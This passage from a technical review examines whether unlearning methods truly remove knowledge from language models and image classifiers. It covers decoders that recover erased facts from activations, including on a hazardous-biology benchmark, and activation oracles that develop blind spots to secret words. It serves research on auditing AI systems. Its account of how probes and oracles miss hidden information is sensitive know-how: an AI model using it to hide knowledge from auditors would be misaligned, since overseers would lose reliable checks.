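| TOFU | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | share of answers that imply the correct one |
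| MUSE-News | 100 passages and 100 questions from BBC articles | Llama-2-7B | word overlap with the correct text |
| WMDP biology | hazardous biology, as open questions | Zephyr-7B | grade from a language model |

### What the decoders recovered

On TOFU, almost every method left more knowledge in the activations than the models' answers showed. On MUSE-News, three of the five methods cut the models' word-for-word recall of the articles to almost nothing, but decoders at several layers could still reproduce a significant part of the text. For all five methods, decoders at the final layers also scored higher on questions about the articles than the models' own answers did.

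One question asks what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. Models treated with NPO, SimNPO and SAM (a version of NPO designed to resist relearning) answered 2004, 2000 and 2001. In all three, the decoder at layer 28 answered 2005, so the right year was readable three layers before the last one, layer 31. The example is not ideal, because John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, which the press covered widely, and a model that had never seen the article might have guessed the year.

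The WMDP results reversed the ranking of the methods. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But with open questions, Reisizadeh and colleagues found the RMU model substantially more vulnerable to the decoders than its multiple-choice score suggested. The GradDiff (Gradient Difference), NPO and SimNPO models scored close to zero in their own answers, but the decoders recovered substantial content from them too.

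This is compatible with the idea that RMU's random vector prevents later layers from completing a lookup. An open question doesn't require the model to compare options, so a partly disrupted computation may be enough for a partly correct answer. Partial credit in the grading may also have raised the decoder's scores, since a decoder trained on hundreds of answers about hazardous biology learns what such answers usually contain, regardless of what knowledge the model retains.

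On TOFU, the model treated with RMU answered correctly 17.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the original. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question and counted only the best one, the RMU model scored 96.7% and the original 84.3%. Unlearning can't have taught the model more about the authors in the questions, so the best-of-64 score must partly measure something other than knowledge, perhaps how varied the answers are.

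### An output layer that ignores the answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues' theorem about information that never reaches the output relies on the fact that the softmax function depends only on the differences between token scores. If moving the activations along some direction raises every token's score by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so nothing the model encodes along that direction can affect its answer.

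Suppose a model has two final activations, h₁ and h₂, and chooses between two years:

score(2004) = 2h₁ + 3h₂
score(2005) = h₁ + 3h₂

The first activation is always 1. The second is 1 when the correct year is 2005 and −1 when it is 2004. The scores for 2004 and 2005 are 5 and 4 in the first case, and −1 and −2 in the second. 2004 scores one point higher in both cases, so the model always gives it a probability of 73%. A decoder that replaces the two weights on h₂ with −2 and 2 gets scores of 0 and 3 in the first case and 4 and −1 in the second, so it picks the right year both times.

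The theorem covers output layers that cancel only approximately. Let S be the answer, Z the token the model produces, C the prompt and μ_S the average position along the direction when the answer is S. Let ε be the largest amount by which any token's weight on the direction departs from a common value. Then

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

If the weights on h₂ were 3.1 and 2.9, ε would be 0.1. With a variance of 1, the output could carry at most 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of information about a one-bit answer.

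A second inequality sets a minimum for the information in the activations R:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

N is the entropy power, a measure of how widely μ_S is spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise along the direction. The output layer doesn't appear in this formula, so changing it can't lower the minimum. But the entropy power is zero for any finite list of possible answers, so the inequality guarantees nothing in those cases. The toy model shows that the conclusion can still hold there.

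The theorem shows that an output layer can hide an answer in this way, but it doesn't show that unlearning causes this. RMU doesn't change the output layer, and in the stag-party example any of the last three layers could have overwritten the year before it reached the output layer.

### Whether the decoder knows the answer itself

Testing on new questions rules out the simplest objection, that the decoder memorized the answers, but it doesn't rule out that the decoder relies on patterns the questions share, such as those Feng and colleagues found in TOFU. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so with a random split, a decoder could train on some facts about an author and then be tested on the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids a similar problem by keeping all the activations from one chain of reasoning on the same side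 of the split. For TOFU, that would mean keeping all the questions about an author on the same side.

Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the decoders with the models' own answers and with the original model. They did not report a test with random answers or a test on a model that had never seen the data.

For the first, Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random-label task. In their experiments, cutting a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered its real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points, so a much smaller decoder might be easier to trust. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels can create an unnaturally easy task, which a pure memorizer does best. For unlearning, a better control would swap answers between questions of the same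 kind, such as one author's birthplace for another's. A decoder trained on the swapped answers could still learn what birthplaces look like, and its score on new questions would show how much that helps.

The second control matters more, because a model can often guess. For TOFU and MUSE, researchers have trained reference models without the forget set. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) had already tested such models' answers in *Leak@k*. On TOFU, the reference got 16.9% right with one sample and 56.5% with the best of 64, compared with 28.8% and 84.4% for the model trained on the forget set. When asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, a reference that had never trained on the article gave the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 attempts. On MUSE-News questions, Lee, Huang and colleagues' reference scored 33.1 for word overlap, about half the original model's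 63.9.

These scores measure answers, and a decoder trained on the reference's activations might score even higher. If decoders recovered 30% from an unlearned model and 28% from the reference, there would be little reason to think that much knowledge of the forget set had survived unlearning. Without that comparison, the decoder results show that the right answers can be read from the activations, but not how many of them the model had kept from the forget set.

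Comparing layers can partly check whether a decoder reads an answer from the model or works it out itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested this with probes that predict the correct sum in an addition problem. The probes could read the numbers to be added in early layers but the sum only in deeper ones, which suggests that the model had done the addition. A decoder that succeeds only at late layers is likewise probably reading something the model computed. But the model may have computed a good guess, so this check can't replace the retrained reference.

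The risk grows when the decoder is a whole language model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different activations, and reconstructs prompts exactly from those activations. A capable enough decoder can therefore recover the question and answer it from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran the missing control on readers of this kind. They used a reader trained to answer questions about activations and also trained on facts about invented people, such as their favorite food. Over six attributes, it averaged 24% accuracy when given activations from a version of Llama 3 that had learned these facts, and 27% with a version that had not. Guessing among ten or fewer options per attribute explains part of both scores, but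 the comparison shows that this reader's answers were no evidence of whether the other model had learned the facts. Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoder has much less room to store facts of its own because it is only an output layer.

### Training a model against its decoders

Reisizadeh and colleagues also turned the decoders into a training method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It attaches decoders to k layers, trains them to predict the forget-set text, and changes the model so that even the best decoders do badly. The model minimizes

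L_forget + α · L_retain − (β/k) · L_decoders

The first two terms are NPO's forget loss and an ordinary retain loss. L_decoders is the decoders' total prediction loss. It is subtracted, so training pushes the model to raise it. The method used layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama-2-7B and added about two hours to training.

After PARS, the decoder at layer 28 answered the question about the stag party with "2 Silicon Valley techies". This is a weak test, because layer 28 is one of the four layers at which PARS had trained the model to defeat this kind of decoder. A different decoder might still succeed. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), another attempt to work against a probe, deleted the direction that the probe read, but the model still recited the text.

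Relearning is a more independent test. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set, then scored it on the forget set. The table shows word overlap on MUSE-News before and after this fine-tuning. The original model scored 56.3 on passages and 63.7 on questions. SURE is Zhang and colleagues' method for resisting rounding.

| Method | Passages | Questions |
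|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| SURE | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

PARS held up best. Its scores after relearning were 35% lower than SAM's on passages and 10% lower on questions. The paper's text gives these reductions as 61% and 19%, which doesn't match its table. On TOFU, however, PARS and NPO both reached 20.4% after relearning, although PARS had started lower, at 13.0% compared with 18.6%.

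The attack also retaught the models some of the text. GradDiff and SimNPO ended far above the original model on passages, which hidden knowledge alone can't explain. Part of PARS's lead may therefore come from its model learning this text more slowly rather than having kept less of it. Training on some facts and testing on others, as Deeb and Roger did, would help distinguish these two explanations.

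Another score suggests that PARS actively suppresses text rather than making the model unfamiliar with it. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured the probability a model assigns to the least expected words of a text, which can indicate whether the text was in its training data. On the TOFU forget set, the original model scored −1.8, the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower scores as better, but Lee, Huang and colleagues point out that a model should treat forgotten text like text it has never seen, and that abnormally low probabilities also reveal what it was trained on.

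### An activation oracle that stopped reporting a word

Decoders can also miss information that is present in the activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles worked worse on models whose activations they had trained on than on other models, the reverse of what an auditor might expect.

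They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from these copies or from the original Qwen3-8B, and asked each oracle for the secret word. Oracles trained on the original model named it 94% of the time, compared with 71% for those trained on a copy with a different secret word and only 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret word.

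Each oracle's blind spot was the secret word of the model it was trained on. When one model kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, an oracle trained on the leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse. The oracles probably learned to disregard traces of the secret word because these were present throughout training but hardly ever relevant to the questions.

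The oracle's activations still contained information about the secret word. When the model had been giving hints, linear probes on layer 33 of these oracles identified which of the five words was secret with about 93% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. This figure may be too high, because activations from the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could learn to recognize the copy instead of the word. In a second experiment, which doesn't have this weakness, Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that fine-tuning had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23. The secret word became more probable again, so the oracle must still have had the information it needed.

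Some failures of oracles are easier to correct. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes an oracle that scored 50% on yes-or-no questions, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the activations were. Its relative scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated cases where the answer was yes from cases where it was no, at 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) recommends that auditors who can list the possible answers have the oracle score each one directly. That would probably help less with a learned blind spot. When the leaf model gave hints, "leaf" typically ranked third among all tokens in the final layer of the oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B, but 8,788th in the final layer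 of the leaf model's own oracle.

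## Memorized biographies that cannot be read from the person's name

A probe can also miss facts that nobody has tried to remove from a model. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They controlled all the training text, so they knew exactly which facts the models had seen, how often and in what words.

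### One fixed text per person

The data covered 100,000 people with six attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Allen-Zhu and Li chose the attributes at random, except that the employer determined the work city. Each biography gave the attributes in that order, one per sentence, and each sentence used one of about 50 templates. One of the people is Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, who studied communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park. Her name appears only at the start of her biography, which then uses "she".

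The main model was a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers and 124 million weights. It was trained on the same text about each person 540 times. Afterward, given a biography up to the start of an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. For example, given Anya's biography up to "She had a professional role at", it would almost certainly continue with "Meta".

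Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it about the other half, whose biographies it had also memorized. It gave the exact answer only 9.7% of the time. It did best on birth dates, which always came right after the name, and got 33% of them right. On the other five attributes it averaged about 5%. A model more than five times as large, trained on 1,350 passes over the biographies, also failed. Fine-tuning all the weights failed too, although the model then answered the questions it had trained on almost perfectly.

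### Where Anya's attributes become readable

Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's last layer at six positions, each just before one of the attributes, to find out where the model makes each attribute available. The probes were linear except for a small trainable adjustment to the model's input layer. Their training data covered about 50,000 people, so they avoided the data shortage that weakened Li and colleagues' probe on WMDP.

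The table shows how often the probes predicted an attribute's first token, in percent. "Guessing" means always choosing the most common token, which works well for universities because many of their names begin with "University". The last column is for a model trained on five reworded texts per person, with the sentences in random order.

| Attribute | Guessing | One text, one position too early | One text, just before the attribute | Five texts, before any attribute |
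|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month | 8.3 | – | 100 | 100 |
| Birth city | 2.5 | 5.9 | 100 | 100 |
| University | 37.0 | 37.1 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Major | 4.0 | 5.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Employer | 1.5 | 2.4 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Work city | 14.8 | 69.1 | 100 | 99.8 |

In the model trained on one text per person, a probe can read "October" after "Anya Briar Forger was born on", but it barely beats guessing on Princeton. Princeton becomes readable after the full date and the words "She spent her early years in", though MIT is still unreadable there. Accuracy on Meta stays close to the guessing level until "She had a professional role at", when it jumps to 99.5%. Accuracy on the work city rises from 13.0% to 69.1% at the same position, because the employer largely determines the city.

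Another set of probes used only the person's full name as input. Their accuracy closely followed question-answering accuracy across the training sets, so they too did badly on the model that had memorized one text per person. An auditor who probed that model at Anya's name would find little sign that it had been trained on text saying where she works.

### Why the name does not trigger the fact

With one fixed text, training does little to make the model link Meta to Anya's name. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, or about 13.4 million combinations, so the chance that any of the other 99,999 people shares both with Anya is about 0.7%. Her birth date and birth city have therefore already identified her when the model has to predict her employer. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model learns something like "born on October 2, 1996 and went to MIT, so works for Meta".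 That rule predicts the training text perfectly but does not help with a question that contains only her name.

Repeating the full name in every sentence made the employer much easier to read early. Accuracy at the position just before the major rose from 2.4% to 55.5%.

Shuffling the sentences helps more, because it sometimes puts the employer first, where the model must predict it from the name alone. With five reworded and shuffled texts per person, probes could read all six attributes before the first one appeared, and question-answering accuracy reached 96.6%. Accuracy was 41% with five reworded texts in a fixed order, 70% with five shuffled copies of the same sentences, and only 4.4% with a single shuffled text.

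In five random orders, the employer comes first at least once for only about 60% of people. Probes could read it for 99.9%, so the model seems to have learned to link attributes to names in general. In another experiment that supports this, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 other people, with five reworded and shuffled texts each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy for the original people, who still had a single shuffled text each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding Wikipedia articles and books instead did not solve the problem. Whether Anya's employer is readable from her name depends partly on what the training data contains about other people.

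### Nothing erased, but no sign of the fact

Because the attributes are random, the model can name Anya's employer only if its weights store that fact. The probe finds nothing at her name because of how the model stored the fact and, as with ELM, which words trigger its recall.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried somewhat stronger probes that could make small changes to the model's attention layers, but accuracy did not rise significantly.

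Retraining can also fail to reveal the knowledge. Fine-tuning on half of the people and testing on the rest is essentially Deeb and Roger's retraining test, and here it recovered almost nothing, although the model could still recite every biography. An auditor who used their recovery rate would at least notice that the test can't distinguish hidden facts from removed ones, because the original model would also score close to guessing. Giving the model the beginning of the biography would reveal the fact, but the auditor would need the training text or something very close to it.

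### The same fact after different words

A model can link a fact to a name and still fail to retrieve it for some questions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a small model, Pythia-410M, the capitals of invented countries in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed such sentences correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never gave the right answer after the prompt "- Capital of X:". A second copy of the model had earlier been trained on other countries' capitals in five different forms, none of which was that prompt. After identical training on the new capitals, it answered the same prompt correctly 97.7% of the time.

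The researchers then kept the failing prompt but replaced the first copy's activations just before the answer with those from "The capital of X is", and accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3%. Replacing the activations at the country's name did nothing. Activations from a sentence about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%. Those could not have supplied the right capital, so it must have come from the model's weights. Jang, Kim and Lee trained no probes, but a probe at the last position would probably also have succeeded after one wording and failed after the other. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before the prompt made no difference, unlike the filler in the ELM experiments.

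Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, explain theoretically how stored facts can stay inaccessible. They prove that, in a simplified one-layer model, fine-tuning on some facts makes others accessible if it covers enough of the wordings in which those others first appeared in training. With 100 possible wordings and 50 facts used in fine-tuning, those 50 facts cover about 39% of the wordings on average if each originally appeared in one random wording, and about 92% if each appeared in five.

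This can't be the whole explanation for Anya. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned on 50,000 people and had only about 50 templates per attribute, so the fine-tuning data must have covered practically all the templates. Xu and Chen's simplified sentences contain one fact each, so their model cannot learn to predict one attribute from another.

That difference may also explain why fine-tuning works better in another experiment. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". Given the first name alone, the model assigned the second a probability near zero. They then briefly fine-tuned it on 50 of the pairs, using one ordinary prompt expressing the relation, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on ordinary prompts rose from 36% to 76%, including on pairs left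 out of the fine-tuning. All eight models tested, with 1 to 14 billion weights, improved substantially. In these texts, only the meaningless token stood between the two names, so the model had nothing else to link the answer to.

### Facts that a model can recall but not build on

Models trained on ordinary text also store some facts in forms that a linear probe reads poorly. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a linear map from the activations at a subject's name could reproduce the model's answers. The map did so for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations tested. It failed for other relations, such as a company's chief executive, even though the test used only facts that the model answered correctly.

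*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports the same spread in OLMo-3-7B. The linear map matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. Both research groups built each map from only eight examples, so a probe with more training data might do better. Fathers are also harder to predict because there are hundreds of possible answers.

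In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) asked what follows from this difference. They call a fact active if a model can use it to learn something further, and inert if the model can recall it but not build on it in a given task. They assigned each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe, and fine-tuned the model on sentences like "The emblem of Italy shows the crab", without mentioning continents. If the model then gives Munich a crab as well, it has built on its knowledge that Munich is in Europe.

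They did this with 70 relations and 11 open models of 2 to 27 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe at the subject's name could read the original answer and how well the model could recall it. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on new subjects at 0.87 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for recall. A correlation of 0.9 means that the probe's accuracy accounts for about 81% of the variation in success between relations.

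A simpler factor might make some relations both easier to read and easier to build on, so Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text. With all four controls, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. When they controlled for readability instead, the correlation for recall fell to between 0.40 and 0.58. The result also held when they replaced the animals with 13 other categories of labels, which they tested on one model. The correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, and new random assignments hardly changed it.

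The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. A model that answers "zebra", the animal for Asia, when given Munich has in effect placed Munich in Asia. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors among subjects. The original model's top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

These controls don't show that readability causes the success, because nobody made a relation more or less readable and measured the effect. Fine-tuning may work much like training a linear classifier on the same activations, in which case a high correlation is to be expected. The probe also used only the 16 directions in which the activations varied most, so a probe on all the activations might succeed where this one scored low. Recall and readability are separate properties, which matters for an audit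 because a model can answer questions about a relation well even when a probe at the subject's name recovers little.

In ordinary models, the gap between what probes find and what behavior shows may be widest for rare facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that how linearly a model encodes a relation is strongly related to how often the relation's subjects and objects appear together in the pretraining text. The specialist knowledge that developers want to remove is rarer than facts about capital cities, so a probe that finds nothing is probably weaker evidence that such knowledge is gone.

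### From invented people to large models

Real training data rarely describes a person in one fixed text, so the failure Allen-Zhu and Li found is an extreme case. Their experiment with added people suggests that varied text about some subjects makes facts about others easier to retrieve. But size alone does not remove the problem, since Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with a billion weights and 20 million people. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites a model with 70 billion weights that recalled only 62.7% of the facts in new documents, even though its developers had added varied versions of the text. It also notes that studies with different data and models often conflict.

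Earlier training can weaken the dependence on wording. In Jang, Kim and Lee's experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B, without any change to its activations, answered 60% of the prompts in the form that Pythia-410M had failed on.

Much larger models also store facts that they fail to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, much as the small model could complete Anya's biography. By this measure, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34% when answering without reasoning first. The standard for recall was strict, since a model had to answer four questions about each fact, including two that reversed it.

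Rewording the questions had no significant effect, so the small models' extreme sensitivity does not carry over directly. The failures were more common for rare facts and reversed questions. When reasoning models were allowed to think before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the stored facts they had otherwise failed to recall. Calderon and colleagues tested only answers, so it is unknown how many of those facts a probe would have missed.

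## Image classifiers, where a model that never saw the data can be compared

Probe results on unlearned models are easiest to interpret alongside results from a model that never saw the forgotten material. Retraining a large language model without that material usually takes too much compute, but small image classifiers can be retrained quickly. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten such reference models in just under an hour on one GPU.

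They used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and ships, with 5,000 training images per class. Their main network, ResNet-18, converts each image into 512 activations, which a final linear layer converts into ten scores. They made the network forget all the airplanes, then froze everything before the final layer and replaced that layer with a new linear layer, the probe, which they trained on all the images with their correct labels. The probe has only 5,130 weights and constants, so it can't memorize 50,000 images.

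### What a probe finds in a model that never saw an airplane

The table gives percent accuracy. "Output" is the accuracy of the model's own answers on airplanes.

| Model | Output, airplanes | Probe, airplanes | Probe, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0.0 | 45.1 | 98.3 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 46.0 | 98.1 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 49.4 | 85.2 |
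| UNSIR | 0.0 | 54.2 | 23.9 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 70.2 | 97.4 |
| POUR-D | 0.0 | 70.2 | 96.5 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 83.4 | 98.1 |

The probe on the retrained model recognized 45.1% of the airplanes, while guessing among ten classes gives 10%. The activations that help a network tell birds from ships probably also separate many airplanes from everything else, and the probe learns the label in its own training. An auditor comparing this result with chance would conclude that the model still knew about airplanes, although it had never trained on one.

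The right baseline is therefore the retrained reference. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, define a forgetting gap:

gap = probe accuracy on the unlearned model − probe accuracy on the retrained model

The gap is 0.9 points for SCRUB, 25.1 for SSD and 38.3 for POUR-P. In their own experiments, Yu and colleagues trained probes to tell a forgotten class from the retained ones in systems that split each example's data between several parties. These probes exceeded 96% accuracy on several datasets, but the largest gap was 15.4 points, so most of what the probes detected could also be detected in models that had never seen the class.

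The same correction applies to attempts to restore a forgotten class. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried this without any images. They fed random vectors to a model's final layer and labeled those it classified least confidently as the forgotten class. They then retrained the layer on these vectors and on others it had classified confidently. Several unlearned models recognized the forgotten class again, but only some unlearning methods produced models that recovered more than the retrained reference did.

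Boundary Shrink and UNSIR also had gaps near zero, but they failed because they damaged the activations for the other nine classes. After UNSIR, the probe recognized only 23.9% of those images. SCRUB is the only method in the table that matches the reference in both columns. It trains a model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set.

### The ordinary case, where only the final layer has moved

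Four of the seven unlearned models showed no knowledge of airplanes in their outputs, yet the probe still recognized 70 to 83% of the airplane images. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. In a well-trained classifier, the activations for images of one class cluster around their average, and the final layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as that average. Unlearning can turn the weights away from that direction while leaving the activations unchanged.

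Suppose a classifier has three classes and two activations, with airplanes at (1, 0), birds at (−0.5, 0.87) and ships at (−0.5, −0.87). The final layer uses the same three vectors as its weights, so an airplane scores 1 for "airplane" and −0.5 for each of the other classes. If unlearning changes the airplane weights to (−1, 0), an airplane scores −1 for "airplane" and still −0.5 for the others, so the model never classifies it correctly. Birds and ships are still classified correctly. The airplanes' activations are still (1, 0), so a probe can identify them by relearning the old weights.

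Gao and colleagues prove that one common unlearning objective reverses the forgotten class's weights in this way if the activations stay fixed. When they applied unlearning methods to the final layer alone, training on random labels lowered accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 0% and kept 93.4% on the others, slightly better than training the whole network. The earlier layers had not changed, so a model can score perfectly on the usual output tests without any forgetting in its activations. When they trained the whole network on random labels, its accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero within the first few steps, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

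Their probe results also show how much the reference matters. The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes on the forgotten classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. SalUn is a version of random-label training that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set.

| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | CIFAR-100, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
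| Retrained reference | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the probe scored about 15 points higher on models unlearned with random labels or SalUn than on the reference, which is good evidence of incomplete forgetting. For one CIFAR-100 class, the probe did better on the reference than on the original model, and none of the unlearned models exceeded the reference. A score of 79% there is therefore no sign that the model kept more than it would have without the class, even though it looks like a failure to forget.

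The reference also depends on the experiment. For one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, it was 77.4% in Gao and colleagues' study and 45.1% in Yong and colleagues' study, with the same type of network. Gao and colleagues trained from random starting weights and averaged over all ten classes, while Yong and colleagues started from weights trained on CIFAR-100 and used airplanes as the forgotten class. Differences in how they trained the probes may matter too. An auditor therefore can't use a reference from another study. Comparing SCRUB's 74.8% in the first study with its 46.0% in the second would hide that it came close to the reference in each.

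Gao and colleagues think it is possible to do better than the reference. They tie the final layer's weights to the average activations of each class, so that training can't succeed just by turning the weights away from those activations. Combined with UNSIR, this lowered probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%, 46 points below the reference, although the model's own answers were then right 12.9% of the time. This is an improvement on retraining if the aim is to make a class hard to recognize, but a probe score so far below the reference is also a mismatch if the aim is a model like one that never saw the data.

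### SCRUB on other measures

The probe gives little evidence that SCRUB's model retains knowledge of airplanes. Yong and colleagues also used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the arrangement of its activations with that of the retrained models' activations. CKA computes the similarity between every pair of images within each model, then measures how closely the two sets of similarities agree. A score of 1 means the arrangements are the same.

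On airplanes, a held-out retrained model scored 0.800 on average against the ten references. SCRUB scored 0.517, below the original model's 0.580, so by this measure it had moved the airplanes further from their positions in a retrained model. POUR-P scored 0.627, the second highest among the unlearned models, though the probe had been most accurate on it. Two models can give a probe the same accuracy and still arrange the images differently, because the probe reduces 512 activations to a choice of class.

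The ten references also show how much retrained models differ by chance. Their CKA scores on airplanes ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84, so SCRUB's result is far outside normal variation. SCRUB fell outside normal variation on all six of the study's measures.

One of those measures compares the direction in which the average activations moved. On airplanes, SCRUB's shift had a cosine similarity of 0.925 with the shift from retraining, close to the held-out retrained model's 0.956. On the other nine classes, the similarity was −0.28 for SCRUB and 0.54 for the held-out model, and SCRUB's shift was 4.6 times as long as retraining's. Much of the mismatch may therefore be a side effect on retained images. A difference from the reference shows that SCRUB did not reproduce retraining, but it does not show that the model still contains information about airplanes.

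The relearning test was inconclusive too. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five airplane images and counted how many passes through the training data each model took to recognize 90% of new airplanes. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes. SSD took 25 to 35 passes and SCRUB took 4 or 5, but by then SCRUB's accuracy on the other nine classes was 0%. A model that calls every image an airplane would get the same result, so SCRUB's speed is not evidence that it still had knowledge of airplanes. Amnesiac never reached 90%, although its probe had recognized 74.7% of airplanes.

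SCRUB also did worse on harder tasks. With 100 classes and a larger network, the model's own answers were still right for 67.8% of images in the forgotten class. The close match between SCRUB and the reference therefore comes from a small experiment and may not hold in general.

### Forgotten images that came back without being shown again

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested SCRUB and other methods on individual images. It also used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, but the models were meant to forget only 500 of the 5,000 airplane images. Most airplanes would be useless for this test, because a model can recognize them after training only on other airplanes. The researchers therefore chose the least typical ones, which models tend to get wrong unless they have trained on them. A model retrained without these 500 images classified slightly under half of them correctly.

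SCRUB lowered the original model's accuracy on the forgotten images to about the same level, near 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on the retain set alone. The SCRUB model's accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed near 50%. Since the retain set did not include the forgotten images and did not help the retrained model, the SCRUB model must still have contained information about those images.

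Before the fine-tuning, SCRUB had passed another common test, which uses a model's errors to predict whether an image was in the training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained model.

Siddiqui and colleagues got similar results when they chose 500 atypical images from all ten classes. The effect was weaker on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised SCRUB from 85.7% to 93.4% and lowered the retrained model from 67.5% to 63.5%, but SCRUB was already far from the retrained model before fine-tuning. They ran each experiment only once, which matters little for a jump from 50% to 100% but more for a gain of eight points.

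The two studies tested SCRUB on different kinds of forgetting, so they don't show that it passed the probe test and then failed the fine-tuning test. Yong and colleagues removed a whole class, so their probe measured how well the activations separate airplanes from other objects. Siddiqui and colleagues left 4,500 airplanes in the training data, so their model was supposed to keep recognizing airplanes and lose only what it had learned from 500 atypical examples. Siddiqui and colleagues trained no probes, and Yong and colleagues did not fine-tune on retained images alone. Such fine-tuning might not reveal remaining knowledge of a whole class, because no retained image would train the model to use the airplane label again. Together the results suggest that a method can match the reference model under a probe and still leave information in the weights, but neither study showed both in one model.

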